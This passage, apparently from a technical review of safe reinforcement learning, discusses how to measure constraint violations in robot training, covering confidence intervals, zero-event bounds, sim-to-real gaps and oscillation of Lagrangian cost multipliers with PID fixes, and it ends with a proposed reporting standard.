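All of these figures are averages over ten seeds, and results often varied widely between seeds. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 400, the fixed multiplier's average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that large means some runs exceeded the budget. The study covers only PPO and one setting of the PID controller. In preliminary tests with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, the frontiers had different shapes.

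### Tightening and loosening the budget

Training one method with a few different budgets takes less compute and still gives information about the frontier. Tomilin and colleagues did this in CRAX, using PPOLag with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The method adapted to each budget on all eight tasks, and tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lost substantially more reward than loosening it from 25 to 35 gained. A frontier that flattens as the budget grows would produce this pattern, because each additional unsafe step allowed would add less reward.

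On some tasks, a simpler explanation is that PPOLag was already using less than half its budget. With the standard budget of 25, it ended at a cost of 6.4 on Humanoid Height and 12.0 on Humanoid Velocity, so raising the budget to 35 should change the policy little. The asymmetry on those tasks may reflect how PPOLag trains more than the best achievable reward.

Training settings can affect reward more than the budget does. On Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered PPO's clipping parameter, which limits how far one update can shift the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. PPOLag's reward rose from 25 to 81 while its cost stayed at about 25. With the original setting, plain PPO had reached a reward of only 64.5, at a cost of 228. Comparing that reward with PPOLag's original 25 would make the constraint look responsible for a loss that came mostly from poor tuning. An empirical frontier has the same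 weakness because it shows the best policies that one algorithm found, so better training could raise it.

### Learning speed against violations

None of these comparisons takes account of how long the robot took to learn. For this, Tomilin and colleagues define reward efficiency, the normalised area under the reward curve:

RewEff = 1 / [R* (T_1 − T_0)] × ∫ R(t) dt, with t running from T_0 to T_1.

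R(t) is the average episode reward after t training steps. R* is the highest final reward among the compared methods on the task, excluding plain PPO. A method's final reward is its average over the last tenth of the curve. For example, one run might have rewards of 10, 18, 20, 20, 20, 20 at six equally spaced checkpoints, and another 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20. Both end at 20. If R* is 20, dividing the sum of each run's rewards by 6 × 20 gives the faster run a score of 108 / 120 = 0.90 and the slower one 62 / 120 = 0.52.

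One minus this score roughly measures regret, the reward lost during learning compared with the best feasible policy. The measure is rough because R* comes from the methods being compared and may belong to an infeasible policy. For example, on Point Circle, P3O had the highest final reward of the four methods, 96.7, but its final cost was 29.0.

Averaged over the eight easiest tasks, P3O had a reward efficiency of 0.59, PPOLag 0.51 and PPOPID 0.48. P3O learned faster than both of the others on five tasks. To see whether faster learning came with more constraint violation, one can plot each method on each task as a point, with cumulative violation (average overshoot as a fraction of the budget) on the horizontal axis and reward efficiency on the vertical. If one method lies above and to the left of another, it learned faster with less violation, so choosing it involves no trade-off between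 speed and safety.

Such a plot shows differences between tasks that are lost in the averages. On average, PPOLag has slightly higher efficiency than PPOPID and more violations, but its faster learning clearly came with more violations only on Point Push. On Point Circle and Humanoid Velocity, PPOPID learned faster and had fewer violations. On Walker Pathway, PPOLag learned faster, and neither method ever exceeded the budget.

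Reward efficiency has to be read together with violations because it also counts reward that the robot earned while over the budget. A robot that drives straight through the hazard zones to its goals early in training can therefore score well. Each point's position also depends on the method's settings, so a fair comparison would run each method at several settings and compare the resulting curves, as a λ sweep does for finished policies.

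### Combining reward and cost in one score

Many papers reduce final reward and final cost to a single number. Suppose an unconstrained baseline has a reward of 30 and a cost of 60, method A has a reward of 24 and a cost of 25, and method B has 15 and 10. None of the three beats another on both. The scores below rank A and B differently because they measure different things.

| Score | A | B | Question |
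|---|---|---|---|
| Cost avoided / reward lost | **5.8** | 3.3 | How much cost does each lost point of reward avoid? |
| Hypervolume, from reward 0 and cost 60 | **840** | 750 | How good are the available trade-offs if the budget is still open? |
| Reward − 0.4 × cost | **14** | 11 | Which is worth more if a unit of cost is worth 0.4 of reward? |
| Reward − 1 × cost | −1 | **5** | Which is worth more if a unit of cost is worth 1 of reward? |
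| Best reward with a budget of 15 | not feasible | **15** | Which policy should go into use under this budget? |

The trade-off ratio divides the cost a method avoids by the reward it loses, both relative to the baseline. Method A avoids 35 units of cost and loses 6 of reward, while method B avoids 50 and loses 15. With a cost budget of 15, only B is acceptable, but A has the higher ratio because the formula doesn't include the budget. A method can also get a high ratio by changing very little. One with a reward of 29.9 and a cost of 58 would score 20, far more than A or B, while being almost as dangerous as the baseline. Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to violations doesn't include a budget either.

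Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, use a percentage version of the ratio to choose the best method on each of four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They have a reason to leave out the budget, since the robot learns from human demonstrations without being told the constraints. On Point Goal, their own method, SafeQIL, had the best ratio, 0.38. It reduced the baseline's cost by 30%, to 34.2, and its reward by 81%, to 5.3. Despite having the best ratio, SafeQIL did far worse than the human demonstrator, who had a cost of zero and a reward of 11.4.

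A second version of the ratio penalises unstable results by adding one standard deviation to each average cost and subtracting one standard deviation from each average reward. On the wheeled robot's button task, the imitation method SAC-GAIL scored higher than SafeQIL on the ordinary ratio (0.68 to 0.64) but lower on the adjusted one (0.34 to 0.39). Neither difference is convincing, because each method was run with three seeds and the standard deviations were about as large as the average costs.

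The ratio fails when a safe method earns more reward than the baseline, because the reward given up becomes negative. On Point Goal in CRAX, FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1, while plain PPO earned 36.6 at a cost of 100.4. FOCOPS was better on both measures, but its ratio is 75.3 / −0.6, or about −126. PPOLag earned less than FOCOPS at almost the same cost, yet its ratio is higher, at about +33.

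Hypervolume measures the area between a set of policies and a fixed reference point that is worse than all of them. With a reference reward of 0 and a reference cost of 60, the area for A alone is 24 × 35 = 840. Adding B raises it to 1,065 because B provides lower-cost options. The measure suits methods that produce a range of policies to choose from later. When it is used to compare single policies, the result depends heavily on the reference point. Moving the reference reward from 0 to −20 puts B ahead of A, by 1,750 to 1,540. *Reinforcement Learning-Guided NSGA-II Enhanced with Gray Relational Coefficient for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), a paper on choosing share portfolios, counts only solutions that break no constraint. In safe reinforcement learning, setting the reference cost equal to the budget has a similar effect. With a budget of 15, A would add no area because its cost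 is over the budget.

A fixed-penalty score makes sense when we know how much reward to deduct for each unit of cost. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, give the example of a limit on a machine's energy use, which they call a soft constraint because exceeding it is wasteful but not catastrophic. A ranks above B if the deduction is less than 0.6 per unit of cost, and B ranks above A if it is more, so the ranking is reliable only if the deduction is set correctly.

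*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of planning and scheduling problems, warns that a single score can hide trade-offs. It first identifies the Pareto-efficient algorithms, then tries 101 weightings of normalised reward and violation and picks the algorithm that wins over the largest part of the range. This avoids choosing one weighting but treats all of them as equally relevant. Suppose reward and violation are each scaled so that the lowest value among the baseline, A and B is 0 and the highest is 1, and the score is α × reward − (1 − α) × violation. The baseline then wins at 37 of the 101 weightings, B at 34 and A at 30. The baseline comes first, even though it ignores safety, because many of the weightings give safety little importance.

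Only the best reward among feasible policies directly measures performance on the constrained problem with a given budget. When no violations are allowed in an episode, the safe reward in *SB-TRPO* (2025) serves a similar purpose. It averages reward over all episodes but counts any episode with a violation as zero. A robot that earns 30 per episode and is unsafe in 40 of 100 episodes scores 18, while one that earns 20 and is unsafe in five scores 19. The score assumes that rewards are positive, because replacing an episode's negative reward with zero would raise the average.

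CRAX counts a win for the method with the highest reward at a cost below 25. Over eight tasks with three difficulty levels each, P3O had eight wins and PPOLag two, but PPOLag stayed within the cost limit in 96% of cases and P3O in 71%. Counting wins therefore favours a method that often succeeds but sometimes fails over one that is nearly always safe but slow. The strict cut-off also means that a small difference in cost can decide a win. On the easiest level of Point Goal, PPOLag had the highest reward within the limit, 34.3 at a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned 37.2 but did not qualify because its cost was 25.1.

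## Why measured safety can be wrong

PPOLag counted as safe on Point Goal with an average cost of 24.9, and FOCOPS counted as unsafe with 25.1. Both averages come from ten training runs, which are too few to estimate an average to within 0.2. More runs reduce this kind of error, but they do not help if researchers measure a different policy from the one deployed, or if the cost function misses part of the harm.

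### Too few training runs

Tomilin and colleagues measured how the number of seeds affects the uncertainty in final scores. They trained plain PPO and seven safe methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task and computed 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated to contain the true average in 95% of repeated experiments. The interval extended above and below the average by about 90% of its value with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. The last row of the table shows how low a method's average cost would have to be for the whole interval to fit within a budget of 25.

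| Seeds | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, as a share of the average | 90% | 40% | 22% |
| Highest average cost with the whole interval within 25 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 20.5 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because the percentages combine reward and cost and average over all methods and tasks.

After five seeds, adding more narrows the interval only slightly, because the half-width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of runs. Halving it takes four times as many runs. With ten seeds the half-width is about 5% on Point Goal, which puts FOCOPS's true cost between about 23.8 and 26.4, so we can't tell from these data whether FOCOPS was safe. On Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway it is still around 30% at ten seeds. On the hardest tasks it stays near that level even at 20, because a run occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

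An interval can also be narrow by chance. On Point Push and on Reacher Reach, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, the interval from three seeds was narrower than the one from 20 because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 did not match them. A reader can't detect this from the three-seed interval alone. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) had already shown that the actual error rates of common statistical tests differ from their stated rates when the data depart from the tests' assumptions. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed runs, can also mislead, since resampling three similar runs can only produce similar runs. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrapped 95% intervals often fail at small seed counts, and that reliable ones would need at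 least 20 to 50 times more compute.

Comparing two methods takes more runs still. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, then detecting a true difference Δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about

n = 15.7 σ² / Δ²

seeds per method. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a late stage of model training, works this out for scores that vary by about 5 percentage points between seeds. A difference of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, 3 points needs 44, and 2 points about 99. The same arithmetic applies to the wheeled robot. If its cost varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 5 unsafe steps, showing that one method averages two fewer unsafe steps than another takes about 99 runs of each.

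An average within the limit can also hide runs that exceed it, as it did for the fixed multiplier on HalfCheetah. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains policies on recorded data, scales the cost limit to 1 and marks a result as safe if the average cost is at most 1. On the DroneRun task, the average over three seeds was 0.68, so the result counted as safe. But the standard deviation was 1.18. If that is the sample standard deviation over the three seeds, two runs must have had costs near zero and the third a cost of about twice the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, avoid this problem by also plotting the share of their 20 seeds whose current policy exceeds the limit.

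### Violations too rare to see

Suppose a finished policy completes n test episodes without once entering a hazard zone. If each episode has an unknown probability p of an entry, and the episodes are independent, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

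For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. Their advice was for surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations and were tempted to report a risk of zero.

Tomilin and colleagues report evaluating a final policy over 128 episodes. If none of those episodes includes an entry, the 95% upper bound on the share of episodes with an entry is about 3/128, or 2.3%. At that rate, about 230 of 10,000 episodes of use would include an entry. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 episodes without one.

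Whether the clean record supports a given cost budget depends on episode length. If the robot can collect at most one unit of cost per step and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, an entry in 2.3% of episodes adds at most 23 to the expected cost, so the record just supports a budget of 25. With 2,000-step episodes, it could add up to 47, so the record doesn't support that budget.

Pooling episodes from different seeds bounds only the average violation rate of the policies tested. If ten policies each complete 128 episodes without a violation, the 1,280 episodes give an upper bound of 0.23% on that average. An engineer who plans to train an eleventh policy needs to know how often training produces an unsafe one, and the ten runs provide only ten samples for estimating that. Even if all ten policies were known to be safe, solving (1 − p)^10 = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the share of runs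 that end in an unsafe policy.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule's pessimism compounds when several probabilities are combined. If a robot can have four kinds of accident and has had none in 128 episodes, adding a separate bound for each kind gives an upper bound of 9.4% on the chance of an accident per episode. Counting an accident of any kind as the same event lowers that bound to 2.3%.

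Repeated testing causes the opposite problem, an overall result that is too optimistic. Suppose an engineer tests every new policy before putting it into service, and each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe one. The chance of at least one such mistake grows with every test. Its guaranteed upper limit is the sum of the separate chances, which reaches 100% after 20 tests. Tangri and Calliess instead fix a total error probability α for the whole life of the system and divide it among the tests. Test k gets a share of 1/[k(k + 1)], so the first three tests get a half, a sixth and a twelfth, and the shares never add up to more than 1. Applied to clean records with α = 5%, the tenth test would use a bound of 7.7/n instead of 3/n, so it would need about two and a half times as many clean episodes. This is a modest increase for a limit that holds however many tests follow. Their full method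 also passes unused error probability on to later tests.

### Measuring the wrong policy

Engineers often switch off the randomness in a policy's actions before use, which creates a different policy with a different rate of constraint violations. Suppose a hazard zone lies directly between the wheeled robot and its goal, and the noisy policy swerves to one side or the other. Without the noise, the robot may follow the average of the two swerves and drive straight through the zone. In other layouts, the noise pushes the robot into a zone, so removing it makes driving safer.

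*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) formalises this in a theorem about limits on a system's final state. If the final state depends on the actions in a straight-line (affine) way, the noise-free policy violates the limit no more than the noisy one does on average. If the dependence is curved, passing a test with the noisy policy shows only that the noisy policy meets the limit. The theorem does not imply that the two policies differ much in practice. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the noise and the optimisation problem, training with noise and then switching it off can reach the best noise-free policy that meets the constraints. That result applies to the policy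 training converges to, so it gives no guarantee for a policy saved partway through.

Measures of training-time safety should come from the episodes in which the robot learned, with noise, and measures of final-policy safety from separate tests of the version that will be used. The two are easy to confuse. In CRAX, the main text attributes the final scores to 128 evaluation episodes, while the appendix describes the reported reward and cost as sums from training episodes.

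The formula for cost can also differ between training and reporting. CRAX defines its constraint with a discount factor of 0.99 but reports plain sums over episodes of up to 2,000 steps. Under this discount, an unsafe step counts as 1 at the start of an episode, 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 460. A robot that drove safely for 500 steps and then stayed in a hazard zone for the next 500 would have a discounted cost of about 0.7 and an undiscounted cost of 500. The mismatch in CRAX is probably milder, because the methods adjust their multipliers and penalties by comparing cost with the budget divided by the episode length. But the estimates used in each policy update are still discounted, so they give little weight to harm several hundred steps away.

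Smoothing a training curve can hide violations, just as averaging several runs can. For example, a moving average over two checkpoints turns the invented run C into a flat line exactly at the budget. Researchers should therefore calculate violations from the raw values.

Choosing the best checkpoint introduces a bias that averaging does not remove. Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a true expected cost of 27, and single-episode costs have a standard deviation of 20. If a researcher tests each checkpoint for ten episodes, the measured averages have a standard error of 6.3. The lowest of the 20 averages will typically be around 15, so the researcher selects a policy that appears well within the budget of 25, even though every candidate exceeds it. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this bias by selecting one checkpoint per seed using ten episodes and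 then testing the selected policy on 1,000 more. In the example, the second test would have a standard error of 0.6, small enough to reveal the violation.

### What the count leaves out

When ordinary training already meets the safety budget, a safety method can pass without making the policy any safer. Plain PPO, which ignores the safety constraint, passed in three of CRAX's 24 combinations of task and difficulty: Humanoid Height on the easiest level, and Walker Pathway on the easiest and middle levels. In two of these it also had the highest reward of any safe method, which gives it as many wins in the benchmark as PPOLag. The loose budgets matter most for PPOSauté, which gives the policy its remaining safety budget as an input. PPOSauté was safe in six of the 24 combinations, including the three that PPO passed. Without those three, its safe share falls from 25% to 14%.

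Whether a budget is loose depends on the learning algorithm as well as the task. On Humanoid Height, unconstrained SAC, the off-policy algorithm, exceeded the budget, but unconstrained PPO did not. Researchers therefore need to run each algorithm they compare without the constraint, and to choose budgets below the resulting cost. Tangri and Calliess chose their budgets so that the constraint would bind.

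Some unsafe events add nothing to the cost. In Point Push, the cost rises when the robot touches a hazard, but not when the block it pushes passes through one. Among CRAX's walking tasks, only Walker Pathway adds a cost for falling. Humanoid Velocity does not, although for a real humanoid a fall would probably be worse than walking slightly too fast. An early fall also keeps the cost low by ending the episode, as on Hopper. Reporting the episode length and the share of episodes that end in a fall would show whether a low cost came from respecting the speed limit or from falling early.

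Published violation totals also tend to leave out the runs used to choose the settings. Tomilin and colleagues searched for good settings on three tasks, with three seeds per setting. The settings in their tables took nearly 600 runs and around 200 billion training steps, compared with 160 billion steps for the runs in which they counted violations during training (four methods on eight tasks). Some of the trial settings were far from safe, and with one choice of its budget discount, PPOSauté ended at costs between 84 and 102 on all three tasks. The sweeps were meant to find such settings, but on a physical robot much of the damage would happen during tuning, before the official run began, and the violation count should include it.

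### From the simulator to the robot

Measured violations can change when a policy moves from a simulator to a real machine. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a fast remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The baseline was domain randomisation, which trains one policy across many simulators with different physical properties in the hope that the real world resembles one of them. For both robots, the baseline policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality.

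A bound that As and colleagues derive shows how this can happen:

real cost ≤ simulated cost + [γ L / (1 − γ)] × D.

D is the average distance between the robot's next state in the simulators and its next state in the real world. L measures how quickly future cost changes with the robot's state, and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the bracket is 99 L, so a small error at each step can add a lot of cost over an episode. If a policy already uses its whole budget in simulation, any added cost puts it over the limit.

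D is unknown before deployment. SPiDR estimates the risk by predicting the next state with several simulators and adding a penalty to the cost wherever the predictions differ, which keeps the robot away from situations that the simulators model poorly. Policies trained this way met the limit on both machines, but the tests were small, with five trials per policy for the car and ten for the Go1. The Go1 never fell, but ten trials without a fall still leave an upper bound of 26% on a policy's probability of falling. Tangri and Calliess, who used SPiDR as a comparison, also found it safe, but they note that its penalty has to be tuned for each environment where the policy will run. If tuning involves testing policies in that environment, violations during those tests should be counted too.

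Safety does not always fall when performance does. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot drove 500 real trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. Its success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0%, but its safety rate was almost unchanged, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in the laboratory. The policy had trained under a limit on tail cost, and the resulting caution may have compensated for the simulator's errors. If the safety rate counts trials, four of the 500 were unsafe, which is compatible with a true unsafe rate of about 0.2% to 2%. The experiment therefore rules out a collapse in safety, but accidents could have doubled without being detected.

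Simulations and real-world tests sometimes measure different things. *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots (2024)*, a study of robots that work beside people, recorded the robot's speed at collision in simulation but the force of the collision on the real machine. Its safety-driven method did worse than conventional training on these physical violations. The study attributes part of the difficulty to how the physics engine calculates contact points, which affects the simulated force and the resulting speed. The number of collisions in such a simulator can be a more reliable guide to the real robot's behavior than the measured severity of those collisions.

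The survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found few studies that certify policies in deployment while accounting for the difference between simulator and reality. Tangri and Calliess have since proposed a test whose guarantee does not depend on the simulator's quality, but their experiments used a second simulator in place of the real world.

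### A reporting standard

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises researchers to keep training curves apart from final test results and, for safety-critical tasks, to add worst-case and tail costs to the average. The errors above call for some further items. A paper that claims a method is safe should report:

1. **Runs.** The number of seeds, the final cost of each, and the share over budget. "Safe" should mean that the whole confidence interval lies within the budget.
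2. **Test episodes.** The number per policy, with an upper bound such as 3/n wherever the observed number of violations is zero.
3. **Policy.** Training-time violations from the episodes in which the policy learned, and final violations from the exact version that will go into use.
4. **Calculation.** Cost in the same form as the constraint, discounted or not, with violations computed before any smoothing or averaging over seeds.
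5. **Selection.** How the researchers chose the checkpoint, and its cost on fresh episodes.
6. **Unconstrained cost.** What the same algorithm costs when it ignores safety, next to the budget.
7. **Uncounted harm.** Known hazards that add no cost, the average episode length, and the share of episodes that end in a failure.
8. **Tuning.** The training steps and violations spent on finding the settings.
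9. **Setting.** Whether each figure comes from a simulator or a machine, and the number of trials on the machine.

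## How a cost multiplier makes violations rise and fall

In many training runs the average cost climbs over the budget, drops far below it and climbs again, much like the invented run C. Algorithms with an adjustable cost multiplier λ, such as PPOLag, are prone to this. They adjust λ in response to violations that have already happened, so the penalty on unsafe behaviour arrives late and lasts too long.

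### The Lagrangian and its two updates

Lagrangian methods combine the reward and the cost constraint in one function:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Take a fixed policy and choose λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is within budget, λ = 0 is the best choice and L equals the reward. A policy that does well against the worst λ must therefore be feasible, and the best such policy has the highest reward of all feasible ones. The constrained problem becomes

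maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ).

An exact solution would mean retraining the policy for every value of λ, so algorithms alternate small steps instead. In each round of training:

1. With λ held fixed, the algorithm improves the policy on J_r(π) − λ J_c(π). It can ignore the remaining term, λd, because the policy does not affect it.
2. The algorithm measures the cost and sets λ to max(0, λ + η(J_c − d)), where η is the learning rate of the multiplier.

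The derivative of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so the second step moves λ in the direction that decreases L. Without the lower limit of zero, λ could become negative and reward unsafe behaviour.

### Why the cost overshoots

As long as λ stays above zero, its value after K rounds is

λ_K = λ_0 + η [(C_1 − d) + … + (C_K − d)],

where C_k is the cost measured in round k. The multiplier is thus a running total of past excess. It keeps rising while the cost is over budget, even if the cost is already falling fast, and it peaks just as the cost gets back to the limit. The penalty is then at its strongest when it is no longer needed, and it pushes the cost well below the budget. The sum in brackets is also K times the signed average violation. Whenever λ returns to its starting value, the signed average is exactly zero.

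In a toy model of this cycle, the budget is 25, the first policy has a cost of 35, and the multiplier λ starts at 2. At each step, the algorithm adds 0.05 × (cost − 25) to λ, and the next cost is the current cost + 10 − 5λ. The 10 is the increase in cost that comes from optimizing for reward, which makes the policy less safe. Each unit of λ lowers the cost by 5, so the two effects cancel at λ = 2. In the last two columns of the table, the λ applied to the policy also includes a proportional term, 0.1 × (cost − 25).

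| Step | λ | Cost | λ with proportional term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 35.0 | 2.00 | 35.0 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 32.5 | 3.50 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 2.88 | 28.1 | 2.88 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 3.03 | 23.0 | 2.34 | 21.4 |
| 4 | 2.93 | 18.3 | 1.99 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 15.3 | 1.82 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 2.11 | 14.8 | 1.78 | 23.5 |
| 7 | 1.60 | 16.8 | 1.81 | 24.4 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 20.8 | 1.88 | 25.0 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 25.9 | 1.94 | 25.3 |
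| 10 | 1.03 | 30.8 | 1.99 | 25.4 |
| 11 | 1.32 | 34.2 | 2.01 | 25.3 |
| 12 | 1.78 | 35.3 | 2.02 | 25.2 |

With the ordinary update, λ peaks at step 3, when the cost falls below the budget. The cost keeps falling until λ is below 2, then climbs from 14.8 to 25.9 while λ is still falling, so the penalty is near its lowest when the next violation begins. This cycle repeats about every 12.4 steps indefinitely. It occurs even though λ started at exactly the right value, because the first policy was over budget.

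With the proportional term, λ jumps to 3.5 at once and falls as soon as the cost does. The remaining swings shrink by about 30% per step. The total excess over steps 0 to 11 is 13.6, compared with 36.5 for the ordinary update.

This illustration does not model a real run. In real training, the response to λ varies across tasks and rounds, the measured costs are noisy, and swings can fade by themselves.

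### PID control

The proportional term comes from control engineering, where a PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) keeps a measured quantity, such as the temperature of an oven, at a set level. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, observed that the ordinary update of λ is a controller with an integral term only. They added the other two:

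- Δ = J_c − d
- I = max(0, previous I + Δ)
- ∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)
- λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary update with a learning rate of K_I.

The integral term, K_I I, sums past excess cost. It causes the lag, but without it the controller would settle at the wrong cost. In the toy model, a proportional term alone would need a permanent excess of 20 to keep λ at 2, so the cost would settle at 45.

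The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the present excess. For very small training steps, Stooke and colleagues show its effect with an equation that Platt and Barr had studied in 1988. Let θ be the network's parameters, g the excess J_c − d, and ∇g the direction in which the excess grows fastest. Under the ordinary update,

θ″ + A θ′ + η g ∇g = 0,

where the primes are rates of change over training. A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation. The last term pulls the policy back to the limit, and the matrix A acts as friction, with a strength that depends on how sharply reward and cost curve. If the friction is weak, the policy swings back and forth across the limit. A proportional term replaces A with A + K_P ∇g ∇gᵀ, which adds friction in the direction in which the cost changes.

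The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises λ while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still within budget. Between steps 7 and 8 of the toy model, the cost rose by 4. With K_D = 0.1, this would have added 0.4 to λ, more than offsetting the fall of 0.21 that followed. Because ∂ cannot be negative, the term does not lower λ when the cost falls.

Stooke and colleagues built the controller into PPO and tested it in Safety Gym. With the ordinary update, the cost in most environments either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. On a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the toy model. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at each of four budgets between 50 and 200.

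Raising K_I alone also removed the oscillations, but it lowered the reward. On the button task with K_I = 0.1, λ jumped between extremes from round to round, so some updates optimized almost entirely for reward and others almost entirely for lower cost. With K_I = 0.001 and a proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady and the policy could learn from the reward in every round.

To compare settings, Stooke and colleagues plotted final return against total excess cost over training, which is cumulative violation without the normalisation. They used a goal task for the four-legged robot, set the cost budget to 50, and averaged four runs per setting. The proportional term produced combinations of high reward and low violation that the ordinary update did not reach at any K_I they tried. It also reduced violations on three other tasks when K_I was below 0.1. The derivative term removed the remaining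 overshoot on the button task and slowed the cost's approach to the limit, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

Later comparisons are more mixed. PPOPID had less cumulative violation than PPOLag in CRAX. The *Case Study* in the documentation of OmniSafe, a widely used software library, also reports that PID control markedly reduced the largest violations on four tasks. However, its plots omit data points more than three standard deviations from the average, so some of the worst violations may be missing. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between a PID multiplier and an ordinary one, even after extensive tuning. On its car task, the PID version had a lower average episode cost during training (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). Those figures pool the episodes of a run, so they do not show whether PID control reduced the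 swings over training.

The recovery data from Belouadah and colleagues suggest one reason for the disagreement. PPO with a PID multiplier returned to the budget faster than PPOLag on seven of nine tasks, but it also had more unsafe epochs on seven of the nine. A controller that holds the average cost at the limit will leave about half of the noisy measurements slightly above it, so it can produce frequent, short violations. The settings may matter as much as the method. On the wheeled robot's goal task, the PID version ended with a return of 6.2 at a cost of 24.6, while PPOLag ended with a return of 27.7 at a cost of 26.8, slightly over budget. The PID version's low return suggests that its constants were poorly chosen. Spoor and colleagues used different constants and found neither update consistently better.

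### Starting value and learning rate

If training starts with λ near zero, the policy at first learns almost as if there were no costs. In the toy model, a policy that starts exactly on budget with λ = 2 stays there, but if λ starts at 0, the cost climbs to 45.6 before λ grows large enough to bring it down. Raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.2 lowers the peak to 35 and shortens a full cycle to six steps. Stooke and colleagues saw the same pattern in real runs, where a higher learning rate made the swings smaller and shorter.

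Belouadah and colleagues varied the starting value of λ for PPOLag and found that large values often led to overly cautious policies, while small ones could cause long violations or oscillation. Their own method, CSPO, gave similar final results for starting values from 0.001 to 0.05, but at 0.1 it too earned less reward and left part of the cost budget unused. PPOLag was also more sensitive to the learning rate of λ and had larger cost oscillations. For CSPO, the learning rate mostly affected temporary swings during training, not the final result.

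Theoretical results conflict on how fast λ should change relative to the policy. According to Stooke and colleagues, earlier convergence proofs required λ to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. The proof for CSPO instead requires the policy to change more slowly than λ, with a policy step that shrinks with the fourth power of the desired accuracy and a λ step that does not shrink.

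Common software uses a much larger step size for λ than for the policy. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists the defaults of three libraries. OpenAI's original code uses 0.0003 for the policy and 0.05 for λ, a ratio of 167, and the two newer libraries use a ratio of 117. The difference in speed is smaller than these ratios suggest because the policy takes more steps than λ. In the experiments of Belouadah and colleagues, the policy can take about 390 steps in a round (10 passes over 20,000 time steps in batches of 512), while λ takes one.

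The right values also depend on the units of reward. If a designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the λ that balances reward against cost is ten times larger, and the starting value and all three PID constants must grow with it. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the cost part of each policy update by

β = length of the reward gradient / length of the cost gradient,

so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. They tested the correction on a goal task with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. The training curves were nearly identical with it and very different without it.

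### Errors in the measured cost

The policy update and the update of λ usually use different estimates of cost. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* explains that the policy update requires an estimate of how cost would change with the policy, so it uses a cost critic, a second network trained to predict future cost. The update of λ requires only the size of the violation, so it uses the recorded cost.

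Errors in the two estimates therefore have different effects. If the critic overestimates every cost by the same amount, the policy update does not change, because it depends only on cost differences between actions. If the critic's estimates are wrong about which actions are dangerous, a higher λ pushes the policy in the wrong direction. An error in the recorded cost changes the true cost at which training settles. For example, if the recorded cost is always 5 too low, λ stops rising when the recorded cost is 25 and the true cost is 30.

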